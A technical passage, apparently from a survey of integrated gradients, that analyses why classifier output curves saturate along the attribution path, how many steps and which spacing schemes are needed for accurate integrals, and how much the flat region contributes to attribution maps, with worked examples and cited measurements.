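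The total has to be compared with the logit of the blank image, because a bias that adds 10 to the logit everywhere also adds 10 to the total without bending the curve. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, uses "gradient saturation" for any case in which the biases contribute substantially to the output. This would include F = x + 10, whose curve is a straight line.

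Batch normalisation, common in networks since 2015, also introduces biases. During training it rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over a batch of pictures. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that both are constants at test time, so the layer only multiplies each unit's value by one fixed number and adds another. The added number is a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that in practical networks these hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

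In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) tested how much classifiers need their biases by setting the bias parameters to zero in over 20 pretrained ImageNet networks. Most of those with batch normalisation stopped working, but AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the VGG networks, which don't use it, lost no more than 1% of their accuracy. When she reduced the biases gradually and retrained, even a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation recovered more than 99% of its performance.

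A VGG network consists of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling, so only its biases can bend the logit curve on a path that starts from zeros. The curve does bend. VGG-19 reaches 90% of its change by 0.49, and in VGG16 gradient times input is far from IG. Grabska-Barwińska measured accuracy on complete photographs, where the weighted sums are large. In a dark picture the sums are small and the same biases have far more influence, so biases can shape the curve while hardly affecting accuracy at its end.

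Zeroing a ReLU network's biases one layer at a time and redrawing the curve is a better way to see when the plateau starts to tilt than zeroing them all at once, which always gives a straight line.

### Normalisation within a single picture

Some layers divide a unit's value by a quantity computed from the same picture, and this breaks the scaling even without biases. Local response normalisation, an early form, divides by the activity of neighbouring units. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, give the formula, here with β and c as constants:

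y_k = x_k / (1 + β Σ_i x_i²)^c

Scaling the image by α replaces every x with αx. While α is small, the denominator stays near 1 and the output grows in proportion to α. Once the sum dominates the denominator, the output grows like α^(1 − 2c), so it levels off if c is 1/2 and eventually falls if c is larger. For instance, if c = 1/2 and β Σ_i x_i² is 99 for the full image, the output is x_k/10 at α = 1. At α = 0.2 it is already 0.0898 x_k, or 90% of its value at α = 1.

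The match with GoogLeNet's α ≈ 0.2 results from the numbers chosen, but common implementations of GoogLeNet contain two of these layers, which could well contribute to its flat logits. This is a derivation, though, and as of October 2026 there seems to be no published measurement that separates the layers' effect from that of the biases.

Transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a list of activations and divides by their spread:

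y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(ε + variance)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Scaling the x's by α multiplies the numerator by α and the variance by α², so α almost cancels once α² × variance is much larger than ε. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the output reaches 90% of its final value at α = 0.0065 and changes little after that.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved what this does to gradient times input. Let R be the sum of each activation times its gradient, taken before and after the layer. Then

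R_before = ε / (ε + variance) × R_after

With the same numbers, only one part in 100,000 remains. Ali and colleagues also observed this collapse in a transformer when they compared the attributions on the two sides of the layer. They found that attention, the step that mixes information from different positions, also breaks the balance, because its mixing weights depend on the input.

The formula applies to a layer whose input is only scaled. A vision transformer adds fixed numbers for the position of each patch before the first normalisation, and those don't shrink as the picture fades. The curve should therefore move while the picture's contribution overtakes that of the positions and slow down afterwards, but this too is only a derivation.

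A whole path can also be flat because a ReLU never switches on. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which deals with language models, constructs a case where IG is zero for every feature, although the output responds to a small step beyond the input. The problem is the baseline, because the output does not change between it and the input, which leaves no difference for IG to distribute.

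### Training

The hypothesis of Sundararajan and colleagues was that the gradients of important features shrink only once the network has learned them.

The flatness of the probability curve follows almost directly from how classifiers learn. The usual training loss is −log S_t, where S_t is the predicted probability of the correct class t. Its derivative with respect to the correct logit is S_t − 1 (Lerma and Lucas, 2023, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*). This derivative is −0.5 when S_t is 0.5 and −0.006 when S_t is 0.9938, but it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps raising the correct logit above the others long after the answer is right, which shrinks the factor S_t(1 − S_t).

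The logits are harder to explain this way. The loss is lower when the finished photograph gets a high score, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve leading up to that score. Hesse and colleagues' bias-free networks classified about as well as the ordinary ones, yet their logits stayed linear along the path. So distance from the boundary cannot flatten logits by itself. The layers must also be capable of producing a flat curve, and training must result in weights that produce one.

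Testing the hypothesis requires copies of the network saved at intervals during training. For a fixed set of photographs, one would plot the logit curve at each stage and record its saturation point and r. If the hypothesis holds for the logits, r should start fairly high and fall as the network improves. A weaker test, which needs only one trained network, is to check whether the photographs with the largest log-odds have the flattest logit curves.

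No such test seems to have appeared by October 2026. The two closest papers measure other quantities. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) maps the logit gradients of a small network, which classifies mathematical curves, at three stages of training. The map is noise after the first pass through the data and has a clear structure by the fourth. But each map is rescaled to a maximum of 1, so the maps don't show the size of the gradients, which is what the hypothesis is about. *MRI Pulse Sequence Integration for Deep-Learning Based Brain Metastasis Segmentation* (2019) does measure size, by summing the absolute gradients at each training step, but it uses gradients of the loss, not the logits. In a softmax classifier, the loss gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, even if the logit gradients stay the same.

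### Logit or probability

The logit gradient shows which input changes would raise the score of class t, even if they raise the other scores equally, while the probability gradient shows which changes would raise it relative to the other classes. If brightening a pixel increases every logit by the same amount, the pixel has a nonzero logit gradient but no effect on the probability.

The logit has a more serious weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the picture to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the logit gradients to anything. In the worked example, subtracting 20α from all 1,000 logits makes the target logit flat at 0 along the whole path and makes the other 999 fall to −20, without changing any probability. A flat target logit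 therefore doesn't show that the network has stopped distinguishing between classes. The log-odds are the safest curve for diagnosis because such a shift doesn't affect them and they have no ceiling.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, partly because of this ambiguity and partly because the probability gradient of the correct class fully determines the gradient of the loss. But methods that use only the gradient at the input may do better with logits, they note, because the probability gradient vanishes when the probability is near 1. Their example is Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients. They recommend probabilities for IG, which also collects gradients from the rising part of the curve.

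The benchmark in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) produced the opposite ranking, with methods that integrate gradients doing better on logits and the Grad-CAM family doing better on probabilities. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice between logits and probabilities as still debated and offers a reason for the Grad-CAM result. It proves that Grad-CAM's map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the logit map of the target class and those of the other classes, so regions that belong to another class cancel out. In one example, the logit map for a different class highlights a boxer dog, but the probability map doesn't.

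Whether to apply IG to probabilities or logits is unsettled, because the case for probabilities rests on derivations and the case for logits on a single benchmark. The choice also changes how much each part of the path contributes. On a logit, IG sums the gradients along the path unweighted, including those in the flat region, which can be large. On a probability, IG first multiplies these gradients by S_t(1 − S_t). If the probability ends near 1, this factor is close to 0 in the flat region and suppresses it. If the probability ends near 0.5, the factor is near its maximum there, and the early part of the path, where probabilities are around 0.001, gets about 250 times less weight.

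Lerma and Lucas also suggest using the logarithm of the probability. It avoids the ambiguity of the logit, but its gradient still contains the factor 1 − S_t, so its curve still flattens near a probability of 1. In their preliminary tests, it mostly gave the same maps as the probability.

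## Choosing the number and spacing of steps

Integrated gradients needs each pixel's average gradient along the path, but a program can compute gradients at only a limited number of images. The simplest approximation, which Sundararajan and colleagues gave in 2017, divides the path into m equal steps and averages the gradients at the ends of the steps:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x'_i) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x'))/∂x_i

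Every gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the cost grows in proportion to m. Adding up the pixels turns each gradient into a slope of the output curve, so the total attribution is

Σ_i IG_i ≈ (1/m) × Σ_{k=1}^{m} g'(k/m)

This approximation treats the slope at the end of each step as the slope of the whole step. The error is small if the slope changes little within a step, but many output curves make most of their rise in the first one or two steps from the baseline.

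### A jump narrower than a step

Take an output curve that jumps from 0 to 1 around α = 0.05:

g(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − 0.05)/0.005))

About 90% of the rise in output occurs between α = 0.035 and α = 0.065. The attributions should sum to the total change in output, which is 1.00 to two decimal places.

| Equal steps | Sum of attributions |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 2.50 |
| 25 | 0.86 |
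| 40 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.00 |

With 10 steps, the first gradient is at α = 0.1, where the curve is already flat, so the sum misses the jump. With 20 steps, the first gradient falls on the steepest point. The slope there is 50, which over a twentieth of the path adds 2.5 to the sum. It takes around 100 steps for enough gradients to fall inside the jump for the errors to average out.

Doubling the number of steps m from 25 to 50 leaves the sum at 0.86, which is still 14% too low. Stopping when the sum looks stable can therefore mean stopping before it has converged.

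Other rules for the sum help in some cases. The trapezoid rule averages the slopes at the two ends of each step. With equal steps, its total differs from the one above only in how it weights the slopes at α = 0 and α = 1. Both slopes are close to zero here, so the trapezoid rule also gives 0.86 at 50 steps.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature spaces its points unevenly and gives each its own weight. With N points it is exact for polynomials up to degree 2N − 1, as *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature* (2023) explains. The gradients of a ReLU network change abruptly, so that guarantee doesn't apply to them. But the points are denser near both ends of the path, which helps capture an early jump, and 50 of them give about 0.98 in the example. They are sparser than an even grid in the middle, so a jump there would be easier to miss.

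### Comparing the total with the change in output

Completeness provides a check that needs only two extra forward passes, one at the baseline and one at the input:

gap = | Σ_i IG_i − (F(x) − F(x')) |

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compute the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the network's score from the blank image to the input, and to use more steps if the gap is too large. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring it within 5%.

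The size of the gap is meaningful only relative to the change in output. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) uses fixed tolerances between 0.005 and 0.02, which are reasonable for a confident classifier. But for the language model that gave "ual" a probability of 0.0062, an attribution map of all zeros would meet the 0.02 tolerance.

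A large gap can also come from a mistake in the code. Bhat and Raychowdhury's printed formula adds m + 1 gradients, from α = 0 to α = 1, but divides by m. On a linear model with m = 50, the result would be 2% too large.

A running total of the attributions from the baseline to each α, plotted over the output curve, shows where on the path the error arises. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes such a plot for Inception V4, and with 500 steps the two lines nearly coincide. In the example above with 20 steps, the running total would jump to 2.5 at α = 0.05 and stay there.

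### Errors that cancel between pixels

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the integration error of the summed path integral, but the proof does not cover individual pixels. Swain and Singhi (2024) point out in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that positive and negative pixel errors partly cancel, so the gap is only a lower bound on the true error.

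The offset can be complete. Let g be the jump from the example, let two pixels go from 0 to 1, and let

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + g(x₁) − g(x₂)

The two jumps cancel along the path, so the output curve is a straight line from 0 to 1. The correct attributions are 2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second. Twenty steps give 3.5 and −2.5, and ten steps give 1.001 and −0.001. Both pairs sum to 1, so the gap between the total attribution and the change in output is zero even though the individual attributions are wrong.

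Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, compared the usual approximation of IG with exact values on three networks for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a ReLU network, the path consists of pieces along which the gradient is constant. They located the ends of these pieces layer by layer, computed one gradient per piece and multiplied it by the length of the piece, which gives IG exactly. Even with enough steps for the total of the approximate attributions to roughly match the change in output, the attributions were off by 24%, 25% and 45% on average. The networks were small, but this is good evidence that checking the gap between the total and the change in output is not enough.

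The exact method needed about 2,600 to 14,000 gradients per image. Sotoudeh and Thakur also counted how many equal steps bring the attributions themselves within 5% of the exact values. They required the error to stay below 5% for up to five more steps, because five steps could by luck be very accurate where four and six were poor. Sums that used the gradient at the start of each step needed 137, 150 and 269 steps on average for the three networks, and the trapezoid rule needed 92, 92 and 223. These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps.

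Without exact values, the next best check is to compare maps computed at two step counts, pixel by pixel. Hesse and colleagues did this for AlexNet by measuring the average absolute difference from a 300-step map, and chose 128 steps. They assumed that the 300-step map had converged because 300 was the upper figure in the 2017 recommendation.

The gradients already computed can be reused when the number of steps doubles from m to 2m. Only the gradients at the midpoints of the steps are new, and averaging the map they produce with the old map gives the map for 2m steps. In the jump example with 50 steps, the endpoints give 0.86 and the midpoints give 1.14. The difference between them reveals the error, and their average is the correct value, 1.00. Given the coincidence at 25 and 50 steps, it's safer to check two successive doublings, along with the gap.

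Deletion and insertion scores are a poor substitute for these checks. In *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024), going from 8 to 128 steps on InceptionV3 changed IG's scores by at most 0.033. But Swain and Singhi found that at 16 steps on the same network, the gap was still 71% of the change in output. The scores probably change so little because they depend mostly on how the pixels are ranked, and the ranking can settle long before the attribution values do.

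### Step counts in use

The most common default is 50 steps. Integrated Gradients in Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, uses 50 Gauss–Legendre points and returns the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the prediction only on request. Seldon's integrated gradients function has the same default number of points and integration rule. TensorFlow's tutorial code also defaults to 50 steps, but with the trapezoid rule. Its examples use 240 steps for a fireboat image and 55 for a giant panda, and according to the tutorial, an accurate result can take thousands.

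Published studies vary just as much in the number of steps they use. Walker and colleagues computed IG with 50 steps, and the Inception V4 maps used 500. Bhat and Raychowdhury give 200 to 1,000 as the typical range. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues themselves needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which they said was because the network is highly nonlinear.

For InceptionV3, 50 equal steps are too few to meet the 5% standard. Swain and Singhi averaged the relative gap over about 40,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and got 17% at 64 steps and 6.6% at 128. Errors at different pixels offset each other in the gap, so the errors in the maps themselves were probably larger.

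Recent studies of language models use larger step counts. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports tests of nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. The gap settled at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but a Qwen model converged more slowly and was given 1,000. *XU-RS* (2026) compares one prompt with 128 reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. Excluding earlier calculations and checks, this takes 28% of the gradients needed to use 2,048 points for every reference. Nobody ran the uniform version, so its accuracy is unknown.

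### Placing the steps where the output grows

The alternative to equal steps is to find the jump first, which needs only forward passes. A coarse grid of outputs cannot miss a lasting jump, because the outputs on either side of it differ even if no grid point falls inside. A grid of gradients can miss it entirely, as the 10-step sum did. (A spike that rises and falls back between two grid points escapes both.)

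Walker and colleagues use this idea in their adaptive sampling:

1. Divide the path into N equal intervals and compute the logit at their ends.
2. Divide each interval's change in logit by the total change, multiply by the number of gradients to spend, M, and round to a whole number.
3. Spread that many gradients evenly within the interval.
4. Weight each gradient by 1/(N × the number of gradients in its interval).

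They recommend setting N equal to M, because this gave the most stable deletion scores on ten test images. In their illustration, 31 of 50 gradients fall between α = 0 and α = 0.2, where the logit rises from 0 to 7.2.

The scheme was designed for integrated decision gradients, a method that multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output curve, but it was also tested with ordinary integrated gradients (IG) on ResNet-101. There, the insertion score rose from 0.513 to 0.532 and the deletion score fell from 0.167 to 0.146, both improvements. The paper describes the effect on IG as minor.

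### Weighting uneven steps

For an uneven sum to remain IG, each gradient must count in proportion to the stretch of path it represents:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x'_i) × Σ_k w_k × ∂F/∂x_i at α_k

where w_k is the length of that stretch and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the 31 early gradients are evenly spread over the first fifth of the path and the other 19 over the rest. The early ones should get a weight of 0.2/31 = 0.0065 each and the late ones 0.8/19 = 0.042. A plain average gives every gradient 0.02, and the first fifth of the path then counts for 62% of the attribution instead of 20%.

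In the jump example, a plain average over gradients placed in proportion to growth gives a total of about 33 instead of 1. Checking the gap would reveal the error immediately, but it is easy to miss when looking only at the map or at deletion and insertion scores, because neither depends on the total. With enough gradients, the plain average ranks the pixels exactly as integrated decision gradients does, so it is effectively a different method from integrated gradients.

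The weight in step 4 is the correct interval length, but the rounding in step 2 leaves some intervals without gradients. With 50 gradients, an interval gets none if it contributes less than 1% of the change or if the logit falls within it. In the illustration, if N was also 50, about 40 intervals lay beyond α = 0.2 and only 19 gradients were available for them, so at least half got none. The weights then add up to less than 1. This has little effect on the sum of the attributions, because the output hardly changes in those intervals, but the attributions of individual pixels can be wrong, because pixels can have large gradients there that cancel in the sum.

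The adaptive scores for ResNet-101 are therefore probably not scores for IG proper. Walker and colleagues say the small improvement comes from taking fewer gradients in the flat region, and they describe IG as weighting all gradients equally. With correct weights over the whole path, taking fewer gradients in the flat region would not reduce its share of the attribution. Some of the improvement probably comes from counting that region less, not from a more accurate integral.

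The fix is to give every interval at least one gradient. Suppose the path in the jump example is divided into ten coarse intervals, with 41 gradients computed in the first and one in each of the other nine. Weighting each gradient by the length of its step gives a total of 1.00, compared with 0.86 for the same 50 gradients at equal steps. The coarse grid requires 11 additional forward passes.

### Gentler allocation and fixed schedules

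Bhat and Raychowdhury also found that allocating steps in proportion to growth left too few for the flat intervals. They divide the path into a few equal intervals and allocate steps in proportion to the square root of the change in probability over each one. If one interval accounts for 81% of the change and another for 1%, the first gets nine times as many steps, rather than 81 times as many. They then run ordinary IG within each interval, from the image at its start to the image at its end, and add up the results. The sum needs no separate weights, because the pixel differences in each run are already scaled by the length of the interval.

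They chose the square root by experiment, but a short calculation supports it. If interval j has m_j steps and an error of about c_j/m_j, the sum of the errors for a fixed total number of steps is smallest when m_j is proportional to √c_j. The change in probability is only a stand-in for c_j, which depends on how fast the gradients change.

On InceptionV3, their scheme needed 2.7 times fewer steps than equal spacing to reach a gap of 0.02 and 3.6 times fewer to reach 0.005. Finding the intervals took at most 3.2% of the running time. With more than eight intervals, some intervals again got too few steps. They measured convergence only by the gap, so it isn't known whether the attributions of individual pixels converge faster by the same factor.

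Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, uses the pixels' gradients more directly. It estimates how fast each pixel's gradient changes along the path, averages this over all pixels of 200 photographs, and chooses the points that minimise an upper bound on the error. The same points are then used for every other image on that network, so the method adds no computation per image. On InceptionV3, the gradients change fastest around α = 0.1. The table gives the average gap for IG as a share of the change in output.

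| Steps | Equal spacing | RiemannOpt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| 32 | 37.4% | 22.3% |
| 64 | 16.6% | 12.3% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

The advantage has nearly vanished at 128 steps, and even there neither column reaches 5%. Swain and Singhi report up to fourfold savings, but for a variant of IG that fades in from a blurred image. For ordinary IG, the saving is at most about twofold, at step counts too low for an accurate map. A fixed schedule also relies on the curves being similar from picture to picture. Swain and Singhi found this for the individual ImageNet photographs they inspected, but the schedule would work poorly for a picture with a late jump.

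Random spacing is the worst choice for a single path. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues note in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) that, for smooth models, the error of a sum over m evenly spaced steps shrinks like 1/m, while that of random sampling shrinks like 1/√m. Halving the error takes twice as many even steps but four times as many random ones. Their method weights the gradients by path position, so it is not a more efficient way to compute IG. As of October 2026, no new scheme for spacing the steps of ordinary IG on image classifiers seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

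## Measuring how much the flat region adds to the attribution

Integrated gradients averages gradients over the whole path, including the stretch where the output has stopped changing, no matter how carefully the steps are placed. Because of completeness, the contributions from that stretch sum to almost zero across all pixels. But its contributions to individual pixels can be large, and on three standard image networks they outweighed those from the rest of the path.

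### Two pixels that cancel

Take a function of two pixels, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1):

F(x₁, x₂) = 5·min(x₁, 0.2) + 3·(max(x₁, 0.2) − max(x₂, 0.2))

Both pixels equal α along the path, so the two max terms cancel and only 5·min(α, 0.2) remains. The output reaches 1 at α = 0.2 and stays there.

| | α from 0 to 0.2 | α from 0.2 to 1 | Whole path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope of the output curve | 5 | 0 | |
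| ∂F/∂x₁ | 5 | 3 | |
| ∂F/∂x₂ | 0 | −3 | |
| Contribution to pixel 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Contribution to pixel 2 | 0 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Integrated gradients assigns 3.4 to pixel 1 and −2.4 to pixel 2. All of pixel 2's attribution and about 70% of pixel 1's come from the part of the path where the output doesn't change.

These values are nevertheless correct. F is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, so the effect of changing one pixel doesn't depend on the other. In the finished picture, setting pixel 2 to zero raises the output by 2.4, from 1 to 3.4, and setting pixel 1 to zero lowers it by 3.4, from 1 to −2.4.

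Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, proved that for a sum of one-variable functions, each variable's attribution must equal the change in its own function, given completeness and two further conditions. The first is that the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of their attributions, and the second is that a variable gets zero if the function doesn't depend on it. Sun and Sundararajan also note that negative attributions can make sense, although negative cost shares do not.

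Gradient times input uses the gradient at the input image, where α = 1. Here it gives 3 and −3, close to the correct values, even though the curve is flat at that point and the ratio r is zero.

Some corrections to IG start from the opposite assumption. Walker and colleagues take it as an axiom that a point on the path where the output curve has zero slope must contribute nothing to the attribution. They reason that if the output does not increase over a step, the gradients there are intuitively unimportant to the decision. For F, this axiom gives pixel 2 an attribution of zero, even though removing that pixel more than triples the score.

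Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, object to the cancellation itself, which they compare to hidden offsetting transactions in a ledger. They require the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in output. For F, the absolute values add up to 5.8 and the output changes by 1. No choice of path can fix this, because every path gives the same attributions for a sum of one-pixel functions. That conflicts with their theorem that a suitable path always meets the requirement. (The corners in F are not to blame, since the smooth function x₁ − x₂ fails in the same way.)

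### The same map with a different meaning

A small change to F makes the flat region's contributions misleading. Let D be the difference max(x₁, 0.2) − max(x₂, 0.2), and define

G(x₁, x₂) = 5·min(x₁, 0.2) + 3·D, with D cut off at −0.01 and 0.01

D is zero on the path, well inside the cut-offs, so G has the same output and gradient as F at every α. IG therefore again attributes 3.4 to pixel 1 and −2.4 to pixel 2. But setting pixel 2 to zero now raises the output only from 1 to 1.03, and setting pixel 1 to zero lowers it to −0.03. A sensible attribution for G would be about 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2, which the rising part of the path gives by itself.

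Nothing computed from outputs and gradients on the path can distinguish F from G. Testing whether the flat region's contributions are real requires running the model on images off the path, such as images with some pixels removed.

Salek and Enguehard's example looks more like G. They trained a small network to separate two crescents of points and found that its output was almost constant away from the boundary. IG still gave very different attributions to points within the same crescent, although Salek and Enguehard expected the two coordinates to matter equally throughout it. Some of the straight paths ran mostly through regions with high gradients.

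### Gradient size and slope

The slope of the output curve is the directional derivative, and one can write it as a product:

g'(α) = ‖∇F‖ × ‖x − x'‖ × cos θ

Here ‖x − x'‖ is the length of the path and θ is the angle between the gradient and the direction of the path. The curve is flat if the gradient is tiny or at right angles to the path. In the two-pixel function, the gradient size only falls from 5 to 4.24 at α = 0.2, while the slope falls from 5 to 0.

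Cancellation this complete is common with 150,528 numbers, though it looks contrived with two pixels. If every number contributed the same amount with a random sign, the sum would typically be about 388 times smaller than the sum of the absolute values. For the same reason, a gradient unrelated to the path will almost always be nearly perpendicular to it.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, plotted both quantities for a photograph fading in from black. From α = 0.3 to 1, the directional derivative was close to zero, but the gradient stayed large. They suggest a cause similar to G, which is that some pictures very close to a point on the path can score very low and others very high, so the gradient has to be large.

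Misleading gradients at different values of α cancel less when IG averages them if they point in similar directions. The sum of 144 gradients of equal size would be only about 12 times as long as one of them if their directions were unrelated, but 144 times as long if they all pointed the same way. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with those at all other steps for one photograph, and found that gradients along the path tend to be correlated. They address this by using a different path.

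*IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) goes further and calls part of every step noise. It splits each step into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part leaves the output unchanged, so the paper argues that its contributions explain nothing. In the flat region of the two-pixel function, the whole step is perpendicular, so all of the +2.4 and −2.4 would count as noise.

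The argument works for G but fails for F, because two pictures can have the same score and still depend on their pixels differently. Without the perpendicular steps, both pixels would stop at 0.2 instead of reaching 1. The output is 1 at both (0.2, 0.2) and (1, 1), but setting pixel 2 to zero changes nothing at the first point and raises the output by 2.4 at the second.

### Splitting the integral at the saturation point

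Miglani and colleagues measured how much the flat region adds in real networks. They chose a threshold ψ, such as 90%, and defined the saturation point as

α* = the smallest α at which F(x' + α(x − x')) exceeds F(x') + ψ(F(x) − F(x'))

They then computed the integral in two parts:

Left IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀^α* ∂F/∂x_i dα

Right IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫_α*^1 ∂F/∂x_i dα

For every pixel, the left and right parts add up to ordinary IG. By completeness, the left attributions sum to the share ψ of the change in output, and the right attributions sum to the remaining 1 − ψ. With ψ = 90%, the two-pixel function has α* = 0.18. Its left part is (0.9, 0), and its right part is (2.5, −2.4), whose entries sum to 0.1.

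A change of variable shows that left IG is the ordinary IG of the faded photograph at α*, with the same baseline, and that right IG is the ordinary IG of the original photograph, with the faded one as its baseline. Left IG therefore explains how the faded photograph gets 90% of the rise in score, and right IG explains what changes between the faded photograph and the original.

The definition assumes a curve that rises and then levels off. If a logit climbs from 0 to 12 and then falls back to 8, it passes 90% of its total change at 7.2, so the right part contains the last 40% of the climb and all of the descent. If the score is lower at the input than at the baseline, the formula gives α* = 0 and the left part is empty. Both problems are easy to see on the output curve.

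A curve can also be flat at the start. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, averaged the output over 100 ImageNet photographs and found that it stayed flat, changed rapidly and then plateaued. They describe gradient spikes as noisier in both flat stretches. The split at α* removes only the plateau, so any noise from the initial flat stretch stays in the left part.

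### How large the flat part is

Miglani and colleagues used 2,500 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and three networks with designs from 2014 and 2015. They attributed the logit of the labelled class, taking 200 equal steps from a baseline of zeros (grey). They compared the parts by the ratio of their L2 norms (each the square root of the sum of squared attributions) and by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. All figures are averages over the photographs, and the cosine similarities are for ψ = 90%.

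| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α* at ψ = 90% | 0.280 | 0.382 | 0.489 |
| α* at ψ = 95% | 0.355 | 0.464 | 0.602 |
| α* at ψ = 99% | 0.493 | 0.606 | 0.759 |
| Right norm / left norm at ψ = 90% | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Right norm / left norm at ψ = 95% | 2.08 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Right norm / left norm at ψ = 99% | 1.57 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Cosine similarity, left and right | 0.259 | 0.350 | 0.469 |
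| Cosine similarity, left and full IG | 0.627 | 0.730 | 0.796 |
| Cosine similarity, right and full IG | 0.879 | 0.852 | 0.867 |

At ψ = 90%, the right part accounts for a tenth of the change in output, but its norm is 1.7 to 2.5 times that of the left part. For comparison, the ratio would be 0.11 in a ReLU network without biases, where the gradient is constant along a path from zeros. At ψ = 99%, the right part accounts for a hundredth of the change but still has the larger norm in Inception-v3. Sums of absolute values give nearly the same ratios, so a few extreme pixels can't be the reason the ratios are large.

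Much of this is due to the length of the flat region. Miglani and colleagues point out that individual gradients are smaller there, but there are more of them. If both parts contributed equally per unit of path, the average α* for Inception-v3 would give a ratio of 0.72/0.28 = 2.57, close to the measured 2.48. The same calculation gives 1.62 for ResNet-50 and 1.04 for VGG-19. These estimates are rough because an average of ratios is usually larger than a ratio of averages, which could partly explain why the measured ratio for VGG-19 is higher than its estimate.

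The cosine similarities with full IG are less informative than they seem, because full IG is the sum of both parts. Two perpendicular maps of equal magnitude would each have a similarity of 0.71 with their sum, and if the magnitudes differ, the larger map always resembles the sum more. The similarity between the left and right parts is more informative. For Inception-v3 it is 0.259, an angle of about 75 degrees, so the two maps differ a great deal. They are still clearly related, since two random maps of these dimensions would almost always have a similarity within 0.01 of zero.

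Errors in the integral are unlikely to change the overall result, though they may affect the left part more because it contains fewer gradients. With α* at 0.28, only 56 of the 200 gradients fall in the left part, and in a photograph with a very early jump there might be ten.

The results are for a path that starts from a grey image and for logits, whose gradients are not shrunk by the softmax. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a vision transformer, so the flat region's contribution to the attribution in newer classifiers is unknown.

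### Whether the flat part makes the map worse

Miglani and colleagues then scored the left, right and full maps with ψ = 90%. To measure faithfulness, they replaced pixels with the grey baseline, 10% of the picture at a time, once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up. The score is the area between the two output curves. It is zero if the order makes no difference, and a larger score means a more faithful map.

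To measure sensitivity to noise, they added small random changes to the picture ten times and recorded the largest resulting change in the map, divided by the size of the original map. Smaller values are better. Each change was at most 0.05 in normalised pixel units, or about 3 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale with the earlier example normalisation values.

| | Left IG | Right IG | Full IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
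| Faithfulness, Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| Faithfulness, ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| Faithfulness, VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| Sensitivity, Inception-v3 | 0.534 | 0.671 | 0.571 |
| Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | 0.771 | 0.915 | 0.807 |
| Sensitivity, VGG-19 | 0.597 | 0.896 | 0.712 |

The left part has the best score in every row and the right part the worst.

The faithfulness scores are the better evidence because they come from images that aren't on the path. If the flat region's contributions were mostly real, as in F, including them should improve the ranking. For example, if F had a third pixel with no effect, left IG would give zero to both that pixel and pixel 2, so it couldn't rank one above the other. Full IG would rank pixel 2 last, and removing pixel 2 first would raise the score and widen the area between the curves. In the three networks, full IG did worse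 than left IG, so on average the flat region's contributions damaged the ranking more than they improved it.

Left and full IG differ moderately, by 11% to 17%. Right IG also scores well above zero, with more than half the area of left IG, so its ranking contains information about the network. The test may also favour left IG, because replacing more pixels with grey brings the pictures closer to the baseline, near which left IG takes its gradients.

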